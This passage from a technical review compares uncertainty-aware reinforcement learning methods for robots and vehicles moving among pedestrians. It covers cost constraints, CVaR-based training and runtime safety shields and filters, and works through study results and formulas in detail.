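| 0.6 | 3.04% | 16.16 s | 3.59% |
| 0.8 | 5.44% | 13.60 s | 5.61% |
| 1.0 | 5.68% | 13.53 s | 6.62% |
| 1.2 | 6.24% | 12.97 s | 7.31% |

Raising the limit from 0.4 to 0.6 saved 2.4 seconds per trip, and the small rise in collisions is within sampling error. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 saved another 2.6 seconds but nearly doubled the collision rate. Each limit had only one training run, so the jump in collisions might occur at a different limit in a repeat experiment. Yao and colleagues recommend the lowest limit at which training still converges, but their figures suggest that an operator should also try the next limit up.

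At a limit of 0.8, the constrained policy performed almost the same as the policy that had uncertainty only as an input, which collided in 5.92% of episodes and took 13.35 seconds. In the training crowd, most of the constraint's safety benefit came with slower trips. That tradeoff may be acceptable for a delivery robot, but these results don't show whether the constrained policy was cautious in the right places or just more cautious everywhere.

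The three versions in the ablation differ in whether training penalises intrusion at all, so the fall from 5.92% to 2.93% could come largely from that penalty. Two further comparisons would help to explain the fall. One would keep the constraint but replace the error bounds with circles of fixed size, to show what the uncertainty estimate contributes to the cost. The other would move the same intrusion cost into the reward with a fixed weight, to show what the constraint contributes.

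### Why the input alone helps less

Giving a policy an uncertainty estimate does not by itself train it to keep away from people whose motion is uncertain. Unless the reward or cost depends on the estimate, the policy can learn this only through collisions. It must learn from the few episodes that end badly that a large error bound made the collision more likely, while being rewarded for every metre of progress towards the goal. An intrusion cost adds an immediate penalty when the robot comes too close to a person with a large error bound, even if no collision follows.

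An additional input can also teach the policy patterns that hold only in the training simulator. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, found signs of this when they modified SARL, an earlier learned policy for crowds. They gave each simulated pedestrian a deviation value ρ and calculated the person's movement as

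movement = (1 − ρ) × ORCA movement + ρ × random movement

A person with a ρ of 0 follows ORCA exactly, and one with a ρ of 0.5 weights ORCA and random movement equally. Training began with ordinary ORCA pedestrians because the policy had trouble learning from erratic people at the start. The maximum ρ then rose by 0.1 every 2,000 episodes, up to 0.5. A separate network learned to estimate each person's ρ from their past movement.

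Pohland and colleagues then added their changes to SARL one at a time: the noisy crowd, the estimate of ρ as an input, and a reward that depends on ρ. They tested every version in 100 scenarios with up to 20 people. Some people followed ORCA, some followed a learned avoidance policy and some walked in straight lines.

| Version | Total collisions | Scenarios with a collision | Time in personal space |
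|---|---|---|---|
| Original SARL | 153 | 26% | 17.0% |
| Noisy crowd in training | 39 | 13% | 13.5% |
| Noisy crowd, ρ as input | 84 | 20% | 13.1% |
| Noisy crowd, ρ as input and in reward | 28 | 11% | 10.8% |

Adding ρ as an input more than doubled the number of collisions, from 39 to 84. Pohland and colleagues suggest that the policy overfitted to patterns in the noisy crowd. Another possible cause is that the policy learned to rely too much on ρ, because it trained with the true value but had to use an estimate in the test. The increase might also be partly due to chance, since collisions tend to cluster in a few scenarios. The share of scenarios with a collision rose only from 13% to 20%.

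The original reward penalises the robot for coming within 0.1 metres of anyone. The new reward sets this distance to 0.2 metres plus ρ, so the robot should stay 0.2 metres from a predictable person and 0.7 metres from someone whose ρ is 0.5. With this change, collisions fell to 28, the 82% reduction from SARL reported in the study's abstract.

Most of the 82% reduction in collisions came from the noisy crowd, which alone lowered them by 75%. Adding the ρ-dependent reward reduced the number of scenarios with a collision from 13 to 11, a difference too small to show that the reward prevents collisions. More varied simulated people are therefore the better starting point for a builder with limited time. The 82% figure counts every contact, and the share of scenarios with at least one collision fell by only 58%.

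There is better evidence that the ρ-dependent distance makes the robot cautious in the right places. In a separate test with noisy pedestrians, Pohland and colleagues compared it with several fixed distances. A robot trained with a distance of zero often collided, and robots trained with more than 0.1 metres often ran out of time. A fixed distance of 0.1 metres worked well only when pedestrians were fairly predictable. The adaptive distance gave the highest success rate at every noise level. Yao and colleagues' ablation lacks this kind of comparison with uniform caution. However, the pedestrians in Pohland and colleagues' test moved in the same noisy way as those in training.

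The ρ estimate is also one of the few signals in this literature that responds to people who will not step aside. In an example from Pohland and colleagues, people who walked straight through a crowd without avoiding anyone received high values. The network could recognise them because it compares a person's past movement with what ORCA would have done. It needs some past movement to make this comparison, so it is little help with someone who has just appeared.

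### Uncertainty in the reward of a slow vehicle

A vehicle in a shared street needs more room than a small robot and can do more harm. Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware DRL for Autonomous Vehicle Crowd Navigation in Shared Space*, trained a policy for a vehicle that drives at up to 15 kilometres per hour. They built their simulator from recordings of pedestrians and vehicles sharing a space at a station in Hamburg. The simulated pedestrians replay the recorded paths and do not react to the vehicle.

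A path predictor gives each pedestrian's future position as a bell-shaped distribution, and the policy receives its centre and spread. Golchoubian and colleagues first had to correct the spread. In an ideal distribution of this kind, 99% of actual positions fall within three standard deviations, but with the usual training method only about 58% did. They added a training term that penalises distributions too narrow to include the actual position, which raised the share to 98%. The new distributions are too wide near the centre, where 83% of positions fall within one standard deviation instead of the ideal 39%, but for a vehicle among pedestrians this is safer than distributions that are too narrow.

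The reward penalises the vehicle when its estimated probability of colliding with a pedestrian at a predicted position exceeds 10%. The penalty is 10 points for a position half a second ahead and halves with each further half-second. The penalty for an actual collision is 20 points.

The formula for this probability removes the penalty when the prediction is very uncertain. It multiplies the area of a disc by the density of the predicted distribution at the vehicle's position. The disc's radius of 2.3 metres covers the vehicle, the person and a metre of personal space. If the spread is equal in all directions, a standard deviation of 1 metre produces a penalty within about 2.6 metres of the predicted position, and one of 2 metres extends this to 3.9 metres. But a wider distribution is also flatter, so the penalised area starts to shrink once the standard deviation exceeds about 3.1 metres,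 and disappears above 5.1 metres. Such large spreads should be rare, since the average error three seconds ahead was 0.73 metres, but they are most likely when people behave in unfamiliar ways. Yao and colleagues' circles, by contrast, never shrink as the error bound grows.

Golchoubian and colleagues report a collision rate of 3%, compared with 5% for a version that ignores prediction uncertainty. This is a 40% reduction, but the test set has only 62 scenarios, so the difference is about one collision. When the vehicle entered people's personal space, its closest approach averaged 0.74 metres instead of 0.64, but it spent more of its time there, 3.11% against 1.80%. The two versions also used differently trained predictors. These results show that the method works in the simulator, but they are too few to show that it prevents collisions.

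A simpler change did as well on collisions. Golchoubian and colleagues trained a policy without predictions and made the penalty for entering personal space grow with the vehicle's speed, up to double at full speed. The collision rate fell from 7% to 2%, again a difference of about three collisions, though 9% of trips ran out of time.

The effect of each reward term depends on the others, a weakness that a planner's cost weights also have. Golchoubian and colleagues show this by changing only the reward for reaching the goal.

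| Goal reward | Collisions | Timeouts | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 7% | 15.1 s |
| 10 | 3% | 2% | 14.6 s |
| 100 | 7% | 3% | 13.3 s |

The uncertainty penalty was the same in all three cases, but the policy with the largest goal reward rushed past people. A constraint reduces this problem because λ rises until the average cost meets the limit, provided training converges and nothing caps λ too low.

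### Combining several kinds of uncertainty

Yao and colleagues' cost covers only errors in predicted paths. In *EIRM-RL*, Zhang, Wang and Wen propose a constraint that also covers faults in the robot's sensors. They borrow the idea from satellite navigation, where a receiver calculates a bound on its position error, called the protection level, and raises an alert if this exceeds an alert limit.

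Their protection level combines three variances:

protection level = k × √(bias variance + noise variance + epistemic variance)

The bias variance comes from the known range of systematic sensor errors. The other two variances come from an ensemble of networks that predict the robot's next state. The average of their predicted variances gives the noise variance, and the spread of their predicted means gives the epistemic variance. For 95% confidence, k is 1.96. If the bias, noise and epistemic variances are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05, the protection level is 0.62. If the predicted means then spread further apart and the epistemic variance rises to 0.35, the protection level doubles to 1.24, which would exceed an alert limit of 1.

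The policy trains under a limit on expected total risk, again with a Lagrange multiplier. The risk at each step is a weighted sum of a predicted safety cost and a term that depends on the protection level. As printed, that term is 1 − protection level / alert limit, which falls as uncertainty rises. With equal weights and a safety cost of 0.1, the risk in the example would drop from 0.24 to −0.07 as the protection level passed the alert limit. A policy trained on this formula could therefore lower its computed risk by entering uncertain areas. The sign may be a printing error, so a builder should check it before using the formula.

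The units also need attention because the alert limit reflects the robot's clearance from obstacles, while the state that the networks predict includes features extracted from camera images, which do not measure distance. Zhang and colleagues report better success and collision rates than other safe reinforcement learning methods, in simulation and in real environments. For use around pedestrians, the ensemble would still need a test with people who ignore the robot, because disagreement between the networks can stay low in that case.

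### When the average hides the worst episodes

Yao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both constrain an expected total, so a policy can satisfy the limit and still occasionally behave very badly. Suppose one policy has a cost of 0.4 in each of 100 episodes, and another has a cost of 0.2 in 95 episodes and 4.2 in the other five. Both average 0.4 and therefore meet a limit of 0.4, but the second comes dangerously close to people in one episode out of twenty.

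Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures this difference. At a level of 95%, it is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, which is 0.4 for the first policy and 4.2 for the second. The formal definition, for an episode cost C and a level β, is

CVaR = the smallest value, over all z, of z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / (1 − β)

Here E is the average over episodes. For the second policy, setting z to 0.2 gives 0.2 + (0.05 × 4.0) / 0.05, which is 4.2, and no other z gives less.

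Pohland and colleagues use CVaR only to report test results. Over all scenarios, the original SARL robot spent 17.0% of its time in people's personal space and their full version spent 10.8%. In the hardest 5% of scenarios, the figures were 55.2% and 36.1%. This way of reporting results works for any policy, however it was trained.

Li and colleagues use CVaR in training. Each step has a cost from 0 to 3. A collision has a cost of 3, and near-collisions have higher costs when uncertainty around the person is high. The program records the total costs of recent episodes, averages the worst 5% and compares the result with a budget of 8. It sets the multiplier λ from the current excess, the accumulated excess and any recent growth in the excess. If the worst episodes average 12, the excess is 4. Once the first term, which is smoothed, has caught up with this excess, it contributes 0.05 × 4 =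 0.2. The accumulated term adds 0.002 per update, so after 100 updates with the same excess, λ would be about 0.4. λ cannot exceed 2, so it stops rising there even if the policy is still over budget.

This scheme uses the worst episodes to set how strongly it penalises cost, but it applies the penalty to the costs of all episodes, so training does not concentrate on the situations that made the worst episodes bad. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their method as regulated by CVaR, because the policy update does not optimise CVaR directly.

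The budget also doesn't rule out collisions. An episode ends at a collision, which adds at most 3 to its cost. If the earlier steps added no more than 5, all of the worst 5% of episodes could end in a collision and their average cost would still be within the budget of 8. CVaR is also an average, so one episode can have a much higher cost than the CVaR. An estimate from 100 recent episodes would use only about five of them.

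In the training crowd, the new method made little difference. Collisions occurred in 2.24% of episodes, compared with 2.72% for Yao and colleagues' method. Li and colleagues also tested three unfamiliar crowds. Two were the crossing and merging crowds used to measure their ellipses, and in the third, three-quarters of the people sped up from 0.8 to 1.8 times their normal pace during the episode. The middle column shows results for the new training combined with the older circular error bounds.

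| Crowd | Yao and colleagues' method | New training, circles | New training, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 26.80% | 25.52% | 21.36% |
| Merging | 19.92% | 15.20% | 13.28% |
| Speeding up | 30.08% | 25.12% | 24.32% |

The new training seems to account for most of the improvement in the merging and accelerating crowds, and the ellipses for most of it in the crossing crowd. Li and colleagues treat the gain in the middle column as an indication of what CVaR adds, but their training also uses a different cost function and multiplier update rule, and the gain could come from either. A version that applied the same cost function and update rule to the average episode would isolate the effect of CVaR.

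With the new training and ellipses, trips were shorter in all three unfamiliar crowds, by 4.6 seconds in the merging one, so the gains did not come from slower driving. However, the robot passed closer to people. In the merging crowd, it spent 6.14% of its time in places people were about to enter, compared with 4.33% for the older method. Li and colleagues explain that their cost prioritises avoiding collisions over keeping a comfortable distance.

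Even the best version collided in 13% to 24% of episodes in the unfamiliar crowds. The worst 5% of training episodes contain only the kinds of pedestrians the simulator generates, so a tight cost limit on those episodes does not limit the cost of meeting people who move differently.

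## Overriding the policy while it runs

A shield corrects a policy while the robot is driving, which training under a cost limit does not do. At each time step, the policy proposes an action based on the latest observation, and the shield checks it. The robot executes the action if it passes the check and otherwise executes one from a fallback controller.

A builder can put a shield around a network that somebody else trained. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, add that safety then has to be proved only for the backup policy (their name for the fallback controller), which can be as simple as a linear formula. The learned policy can be any network. But the shield works only if its check and its fallback work, and both can fail around people.

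### What triggers the override

Some shields override the policy when an uncertainty estimate exceeds a threshold. Others predict what will happen if the robot takes the policy's proposed action, and override that action if the prediction includes a collision or a state from which the robot can't avoid one.

An uncertainty threshold can be used without forecasting anyone's path, but it misses mistakes the policy makes when its estimated uncertainty is low. When Lütjens and colleagues tested their estimator on pedestrians who would not step aside, uncertainty did not rise significantly, so a threshold probably would not have triggered an override. A threshold can also trigger one when there is no danger, for example when the policy is uncertain whether to pass left or right of someone ten metres away.

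An outcome check can catch a confident mistake. If a woman is walking straight at the robot and the policy drives on because people in training always moved aside, a predictor that extends her current velocity will forecast a collision, and the check will reject the proposal without needing any sign that she is unusual. However, a predictor trained only on people who step aside may forecast that she will too, and so repeat the policy's error. Outcome checks also miss people the detector has not found, turns the forecast does not allow for, and anything that happens after the forecast ends.

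For pedestrians who ignore the robot, an outcome check is therefore the better trigger, provided its forecasts do not assume cooperation. An uncertainty estimate is still useful for deciding how much room to leave around the forecast.

### A threshold on uncertainty

Flögel and colleagues tried three ways of using their uncertainty estimates to decide when to override the policy. They could not find settings by hand that made a sigmoid function work. A network trained on recorded runs to predict collisions performed well only when noise disturbed the robot's actions. They settled on a rule with fixed thresholds that switches control to ORCA when the robot is uncertain, close to someone and approaching them. ORCA then treats each person as 1.5 times as wide as observed, which keeps the robot further away.

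The robot counts as uncertain if either the epistemic uncertainty about its heading or the spread inside the part of the network that interprets the scene exceeds its threshold. With dropout, the thresholds are 0.03 for the heading and 0.3 for the scene. With an ensemble, they are 0.08 and 0.0033, so the scene threshold is about 90 times lower. Anyone who changes the estimator has to set the thresholds again.

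The rule smooths the estimates over recent steps because single readings are noisy, but this delays the override slightly. If the heading estimate jumps from 0.01 to 0.06 and stays there, a four-step average reaches 0.0225 after one step and 0.035 after two, so it crosses the threshold one step late.

The preprint's formulas for "close" and "approaching" seem to contradict its text. The printed test for closeness is

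distance + 0.5 × relative speed < 0.9

According to this formula, a person approaching faster has to be nearer before the rule applies, and at relative speeds of 1.8 metres per second or more it never applies. The printed test for approaching is true when the distance has grown or stayed the same since the last step. The text describes the opposite, because it says that the danger is over once the robot is moving away. The intended conditions are presumably

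distance − 0.5 × relative speed < 0.9

distance now ≤ distance one step earlier

The paper appeared in the proceedings of IROS, a robotics conference, in October 2025. Anyone who implements the rule should check the formulas in that version.

Even the intended rule acts late, because a pedestrian walking at 1.34 metres per second towards a robot driving at 1 metre per second comes within range at 2.07 metres, only 0.9 seconds before they would meet. Their widths, which this calculation ignores, would shorten the time further.

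The table shows the share of collisions that the override prevented, compared with the same policy without it.

| Disturbance | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on observations | 100% | 79% |
| More people | 81% | 59% |
| Faster people | 56% | 16% |
| Noise on actions | 6% | 0% |

The low figures for action noise are probably due more to the fallback than to the trigger. This noise imitates poor grip on the ground by changing the robot's heading and speed after the controller has chosen them. It presumably disturbs ORCA's commands as much as the policy's, so switching to ORCA helps little.

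With the ensemble, the override prevented 16% of collisions when people moved faster, although the ensemble's heading estimate did not respond to faster people at all. A rise in that estimate therefore cannot explain the result. The ensemble's uncertainty was high even in undisturbed scenes, so perhaps it was already over a threshold in some of them and the rule worked as a simple proximity rule. A version with the closeness and approach conditions but no uncertainty condition would show how much the estimate contributes, but Flögel and colleagues do not report one. They also do not report how often the override fired or how ORCA performed alone.

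The percentages are probably higher than a builder should expect in other conditions, because Flögel and colleagues set the thresholds by studying how uncertainty responded to the same four disturbances. They acknowledge that the method needs such an analysis in advance. A fairer test would set the thresholds on two of the disturbances and measure collisions under the other two. It should also include pedestrians who ignore the robot, since none of the four disturbances represents them.

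The preprint's first version includes another test, which the later version omits. A policy trained with one person had to cross a circle of several people, and it collided in 32 of 100 episodes. With the override, it reached its goal every time without a collision, and intrusions into personal space fell from 966 to 189. The test did not include a run in which the fallback, ORCA, drove the whole way, so we cannot tell whether the combination did better than ORCA would have alone.

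### Checking that the robot can still recover

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) proposed an outcome check that covers more than the next collision. Before the robot executes a proposed action, the shield simulates that action for one step, then simulates the backup policy for up to N further steps. It accepts the action only if the backup policy avoids unsafe states and reaches one where the robot can stay safe indefinitely. Bastani calls a state recoverable if the backup policy can do this from there.

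For example, a robot driving towards a wall at 1 metre per second chooses an action every quarter of a second. It can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs half a metre to stop. When the wall is 0.95 metres away, the policy proposes to keep going. That would leave 0.70 metres, which is enough to stop, so the shield accepts. At the next decision, continuing would leave only 0.45 metres, so the shield rejects it and the robot brakes, stopping 0.20 metres from the wall.

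The proof follows the same steps. The robot starts in a recoverable position. If the policy's proposed action leads to another recoverable position, the robot executes it. Otherwise, the robot takes the next step of the recovery that the shield has already checked, which also keeps it recoverable. The robot therefore stays recoverable whatever the policy proposes.

The backup policy has two parts. A recovery policy brings the robot to a safe resting state, and an equilibrium policy keeps it there. For a car, the recovery policy may just apply the brakes. For other machines, engineers can train it. Bastani trains the recovery policy from states that the learned policy reaches, since it will have to take over in those states.

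The guarantee assumes an exact model of how the robot and its surroundings will move, and sensors that locate every obstacle accurately. Bastani leaves unknown dynamics, partial observation and several interacting robots to future work. The experiments used only the cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole.

The learned cart-pole policy was trained on runs of 200 steps. In runs of that length, it was as safe as the shielded version and travelled further. In runs five times longer, it spent almost no time in safe states, while the shielded version stayed safe throughout. A third version, whose backup policy could balance the pole but not recover from a wider range of states, was also safe but hardly moved. The backup policy therefore affects how useful the robot is as well as how safe it is, because a more capable one lets the shield accept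 more proposed actions.

A stopped robot stays clear of a wall forever, but a pedestrian who is not looking can walk into it. Stopping is therefore permanently safe only if people walk around a stationary robot, or if the operator decides that contact with a stopped robot is acceptable. In a simulator where pedestrians don't react to the robot, neither may be true, and the shield may then have no safe end state to check for. *CoCoNav* records every step at which neither the plan nor any fallback passes its check, rather than assuming that a safe end state exists.

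Random movement is a further difficulty. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances and acknowledges that safety generally cannot be guaranteed there. Goodall and Belardinelli object that its heuristics break the original guarantee. They also say that a version that simulates many random outcomes scales poorly when the required level of safety is high. Simple arithmetic supports this second point. To show with 95% confidence that a recovery fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a shield would need about 30,000 simulated recoveries without a failure at every decision.

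### A filter built from conformal bounds

In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) use a network to predict everyone's position for the next seven steps, or 0.7 seconds. To account for errors in these forecasts, they use conformal prediction to give each one an error radius, calculated from recorded paths. They then simulate where the learned policy would take the robot over the same seven steps.

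A second network, the filter, receives the forecasts, the radii and the policy's planned route. It outputs seven commands, and the robot executes the first before the process repeats. Training rewards the filter for staying close to the policy's route and penalises it for steering the robot into the circles around the forecasts. Each circle includes the error radius and a fixed minimum distance. If the policy's route already avoids the circles, the filter should reproduce it almost exactly.

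The filter thus adjusts the action at every step instead of choosing between two controllers. This makes the robot's movement smoother, but the guarantee now depends on the filter's route staying outside the circles. Under that assumption, Strawn and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of coming too close to anyone. They acknowledge that training satisfies the assumption only approximately, and their procedure doesn't check it while the robot drives. A builder could add this check with little computation, since six people and seven steps require only 42 distance comparisons, and a fallback controller could take over if any of them fails.

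The proof also assumes that the robot's movement does not change how people move. To examine this, Strawn and colleagues grouped test runs by how close the simulated people came to one another and compared the prediction errors. The errors looked almost the same in all the groups that came within 3.5 metres, which is some evidence that close encounters do not make the forecasts much worse. The comparison does not show whether people would respond differently to a robot with the filter than to the robot in the recorded runs.

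As printed, the calibration procedure divides the permitted failure rate of 1% by the 80 steps of a typical run, which leaves 0.0125% per step. With 1,000 calibration paths and one error from each at every prediction step, the bound is the 1,001st smallest error, which the procedure sets to infinity. A finite bound would need at least 7,999 paths. The experiments used finite circles, so Strawn and colleagues may have divided by the seven forecast steps instead, or taken several errors from each path.

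They tested the filter with two controllers, ORCA and the published learned policy GA3C. The table gives results for 1,000 runs among four simulated people. A timeout is a run in which the robot did not reach its goal in time.

| Controller | Collisions | Timeouts | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA3C | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
| GA3C with filter | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
| ORCA | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| ORCA with filter | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

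The filter prevented about 80% of GA3C's collisions and added 0.8 seconds to the average trip. The drop in collisions is far too large to be chance. With ORCA, the change in collisions is too small to distinguish from chance with this many runs, and the fall in timeouts is just under two standard errors. Timeouts fell by 44%, but Strawn and colleagues claim 67% in their introduction and results, a figure that may come from the runs with two or six people. ORCA alone collided less often than GA3C with the filter but timed out more often. In total, 30 of ORCA's runs ended in a collision or timeout, compared with 18 for GA3C with the filter.

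For comparison, Strawn and colleagues trained a filter with error bounds from a Gaussian (bell-curve) model. Its circles contained every actual position, compared with 99% for the conformal filter's circles, but its trips took 10.05 seconds. The conformal filter was therefore less cautious but still met its 1% target.

In all these runs, the simulated people followed the same learned avoidance policy as in the recordings used for training and calibration. The experiment shows that the filter can correct a flawed robot policy when people behave as they did in the recordings, but not whether it can do so when they behave differently. Strawn and colleagues suggest adaptive conformal bounds for that case. They also trained a separate filter for each controller, so it is still unknown whether a filter would work with a policy it was not trained with.

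The look-ahead can also approve a route that stays outside every circle for 0.7 seconds but leaves the robot trapped by the eighth step. Bastani's check prevents this by accepting an action only if the robot can still complete a recovery afterwards. Combining that requirement with conformal circles would be a natural next step, but it would still depend on finding a safe end state among people.

### Recovery when the dynamics are unknown

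Bastani's shield needs an exact model of how the system moves. Goodall and Belardinelli replace that model with a Gaussian process, which is learned from data and gives each prediction as a bell curve. The curve is narrow near recorded examples and widens to a fixed maximum far from them, which makes the shield stricter where data is scarce. Hein and colleagues found that ReLU networks lack this behaviour.

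Like Bastani's, the check covers one step of the learned policy followed by N steps of the backup policy. But at each step the shield predicts a spread of possible positions instead of a single one, and uses that spread to make the next prediction, so uncertainty from the model and from noise accumulates along the recovery. The shield accepts the proposal if the robot remains safe and returns to a known safe region with at least the required probability. The formulas give this probability without random simulations, so the computing time grows only with the length of the recovery.

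Setting a shorter recovery length reduces computation but gives the backup policy less time to reach the safe region, so the shield rejects more proposals. Goodall and Belardinelli find that adding steps beyond some length makes little difference.

Their theorem states that the shielded policy stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε over a chosen period. It requires the builder to supply a backup policy with a region that it never leaves, whatever disturbance occurs, and to start the robot inside that region. It also requires disturbances with known limits, normally distributed sensor noise of known size, and a properly calibrated model. The failure probabilities allowed at the individual steps must add up to ε.

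The last requirement is severe for a robot that works all day. A robot that makes six decisions a second makes 172,800 in an eight-hour shift. To keep the total risk at 1%, the shield's tolerance, the failure probability it accepts at each decision, can be only about one in 17 million. Goodall and Belardinelli also allow the tolerance to shrink over time so that the guarantee holds indefinitely. With their example formula and a total risk of 1%, the tolerance falls to about one in a billion after 1,000 decisions, which take less than three minutes.

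Such small probabilities depend on the tails of the predicted bell curves. At each step, the method replaces the true distribution with a bell curve of the same mean and spread, which may be accurate near the centre but poor in the tails. A bell curve would fit especially badly if the true distribution had two separate branches, like the paths of people at a fork.

Goodall and Belardinelli report no safety violations in a set of continuous control tasks. Their method meets a need for robots whose own movement is hard to model, for example on wet or loose ground. It helps less with pedestrians, because the theorem assumes a backup policy that is safe against every permitted disturbance, which is the hardest part to provide around people.

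### Switching without flicker

A shield that swaps controllers can make the robot's movement abrupt, as Lütjens and colleagues objected. The policy may be about to pass a person on the left when the fallback steers right. If the trigger keeps switching on and off, the robot can waver in front of someone who is trying to judge which way it will go.

Control can easily switch back and forth between the policy and the controller that overrides it when a signal stays near its threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.03, the readings 0.028, 0.032, 0.029, 0.031, 0.027, 0.033, 0.026 and 0.019 change the controller six times in eight steps, or less than a second and a half at six decisions a second.

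The usual remedy is to set separate levels for switching on and off. If the fallback takes over above 0.03 and hands back control only below 0.02, the same readings cause two changes, one at the second reading and one at the last. However, each false alarm lasts longer, so the gap between the levels should reflect how much the signal normally fluctuates.

The conditions on distance need the same treatment. Under the intended version of Flögel and colleagues' rule, the override ends as soon as the distance to the nearest person increases. At six readings a second, a robot approaching someone at 0.3 metres per second gets only 5 centimetres closer between readings, so a tracking error of a few centimetres can make the distance seem to grow. Requiring the distance to increase over several readings would prevent the override from ending too early.

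In Bastani's method, control returns to the policy as soon as the check accepts a proposed action, so a robot near the limit can alternate between driving on and braking. The designer can safely delay this return for any length of time, because each step of the backup policy keeps the robot recoverable. Delaying the switch to the backup policy is unsafe, since one unchecked step may leave the robot without a recovery.

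Blending the two controllers' commands to soften the override creates an action that the shield has not checked. As with averaged dropout passes, a left turn and a right turn can combine into a course straight at the person. It is better to limit acceleration and turning within the fallback itself and to include those limits in the simulated recovery. The shield then intervenes earlier because the simulation accounts for gentler braking.

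A policy with a memory of past observations should keep receiving new ones while the fallback drives. Otherwise it resumes control with outdated information about where people are.

### Whether to train with the shield on

Strawn and colleagues add their filter after training, partly because many applications don't allow a policy to be retrained. This is the simplest arrangement, but the filter can put the robot in positions that the policy never reached by itself. After an emergency stop, for instance, the robot may be at an angle close to a wall with people on one side. If the policy never started from such positions in training, it may handle them badly just after it regains control.

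Training with the shield on exposes the policy to these situations and protects a real robot and the people near it. However, the policy may come to depend on the shield. If the training program credits a dangerous proposal with the good result of the fallback's action, the policy learns to favor dangerous proposals. The program should therefore record the action the robot executed, or give a small penalty for each override.

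Goodall and Belardinelli keep the shield on whenever the agent acts in the real environment, and use the resulting data to train the Gaussian process. They then train the policy in episodes simulated by that model, where it can try unsafe actions and learn their consequences without harming anyone. Running the shield's check at every step takes up most of the training time.

For a robot among pedestrians, this arrangement depends on how well the people are simulated. Because the shield prevents near-collisions, a model built from shielded driving has little data on them, so its predictions may be poorest for the encounters that matter most. An engineer who trains in an ordinary crowd simulator can avoid this by leaving the shield off at first and switching it on for the last part of training.

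In either case, an assessor should test the finished policy with the shield on and off, and count the overrides per hour. Two systems can have the same collision rate even if one needs an override every minute and the other needs one a day. The first would be far more likely to hit a person whose movement the shield predicts wrongly.

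## Choosing the cautious action

An alarm or a failed safety check rules out the robot's current plan but doesn't determine what it should do instead. The robot can slow down, stop, steer wide, hand over to a simpler controller or call a human operator. All of these take time, and any of them can cause a collision in some encounters even though it prevents one in others.

### How early a stop must begin

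Assume a robot moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.17 seconds to react, about one scan at six scans a second, and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 0.17 metres while reacting and 0.5 metres while braking, so it needs 0.67 metres and 1.17 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.64 metres, and one running at 2 metres per second covers 2.34 metres. To have stopped by the time they meet, the robot needs a free gap at the alarm of at least 2.31 metres for the walker and 3.01 metres for the runner. In both cases, the alarm must come about one second before they would meet if the robot did not brake.

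| Robot's speed | Distance to stop | Time to stop | Gap needed, walker | Gap needed, runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.67 m | 1.17 s | 2.31 m | 3.01 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.21 m | 0.67 s | 1.15 m | 1.55 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.07 m | 0.42 s | 0.66 m | 0.91 m |

These gaps leave no time to notice a problem. Suppose again that cooperative pedestrians begin to turn at 3 metres, so a walker who ignores the robot looks the same as they do until then. If the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the gap shrinks from 3 metres to 2.31 in 0.29 seconds, less than two scans. The detectors in Mittag and colleagues' comparison took 11 steps or more on average. The robot would have almost six scans to recognise the problem at half speed, and eight at quarter speed.

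An alarm about someone who will not step aside is therefore likely to come too late for a robot at full speed. The robot should already have slowed down for any person approaching within a few metres, whether or not that person seemed unusual. In its intended form, the distance rule that triggers Flögel and colleagues' override would activate at 2.1 metres for this walker, slightly too late for the robot to stop.

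Stopping works well when the pedestrian is looking, because a stationary robot is easy to walk around. It also cuts the energy of a collision by about two-thirds, because the relative speed is 1.4 metres per second instead of 2.4. But a pedestrian looking at a phone may still walk into the stopped robot, and a robot that stops in a doorway or on a crossing creates a new hazard.

### Slowing down or steering away

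Kahn and colleagues made their robots slow down wherever collision predictions were uncertain. Lütjens and colleagues removed speed from the penalty and made their robots turn away instead. They argue that slowing or stopping is not always safe, for example on a motorway or when other agents are trying to cause a collision. Flögel and colleagues considered reducing speed but rejected it because slowing is not always safe when people move fast.

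Kahn and colleagues wanted to protect robots that were learning among fixed obstacles, which is a different problem from navigating around pedestrians. Among fixed obstacles, slowing down always softens a collision and stopping prevents it. Their cost function squares only the robot's own speed, so the cost would be zero for a stopped robot even if a person ran into it.

However, little evidence supports the case against slowing. Flögel and colleagues cite Lütjens and colleagues, who support it only with their two examples. Neither group compared a robot that slows with one that steers in the same encounters.

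The objection also holds for pedestrians, as a crossing encounter shows. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from a woman's path, and she is 2.8 metres from the point where their paths cross. She walks at 1.4 metres per second and ignores the robot. The robot's radius is 0.35 metres and hers is 0.25, so they touch if their centres come within 0.6 metres. The robot reacts and brakes as before.

| Robot's action | Where the robot is when she reaches the crossing point | Result |
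|---|---|---|
| Keeps going at 1 m/s | 1 m past her line | Centres stay at least 0.81 m apart |
| Slows to 0.5 m/s | 0.21 m past her line | Contact |
| Stops | 0.33 m short of her line | Contact |

If the robot starts 2 metres from her path instead of 1, braking becomes the safer action. It stops the robot 1.33 metres short of the crossing point, whereas keeping its speed would bring it there at the same moment as her. Slowing is therefore a good general precaution when a pedestrian is still far off, but a poor automatic response once the robot is about to cross in front of them.

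Steering wide lets the person walk past without having to react. It takes about as long as stopping. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second that could turn 45 degrees instantly would need about one second, including its reaction time, to move 0.6 metres sideways, and a real robot would need longer. Steering is the better choice when the person's direction is clear and there is open space to one side.

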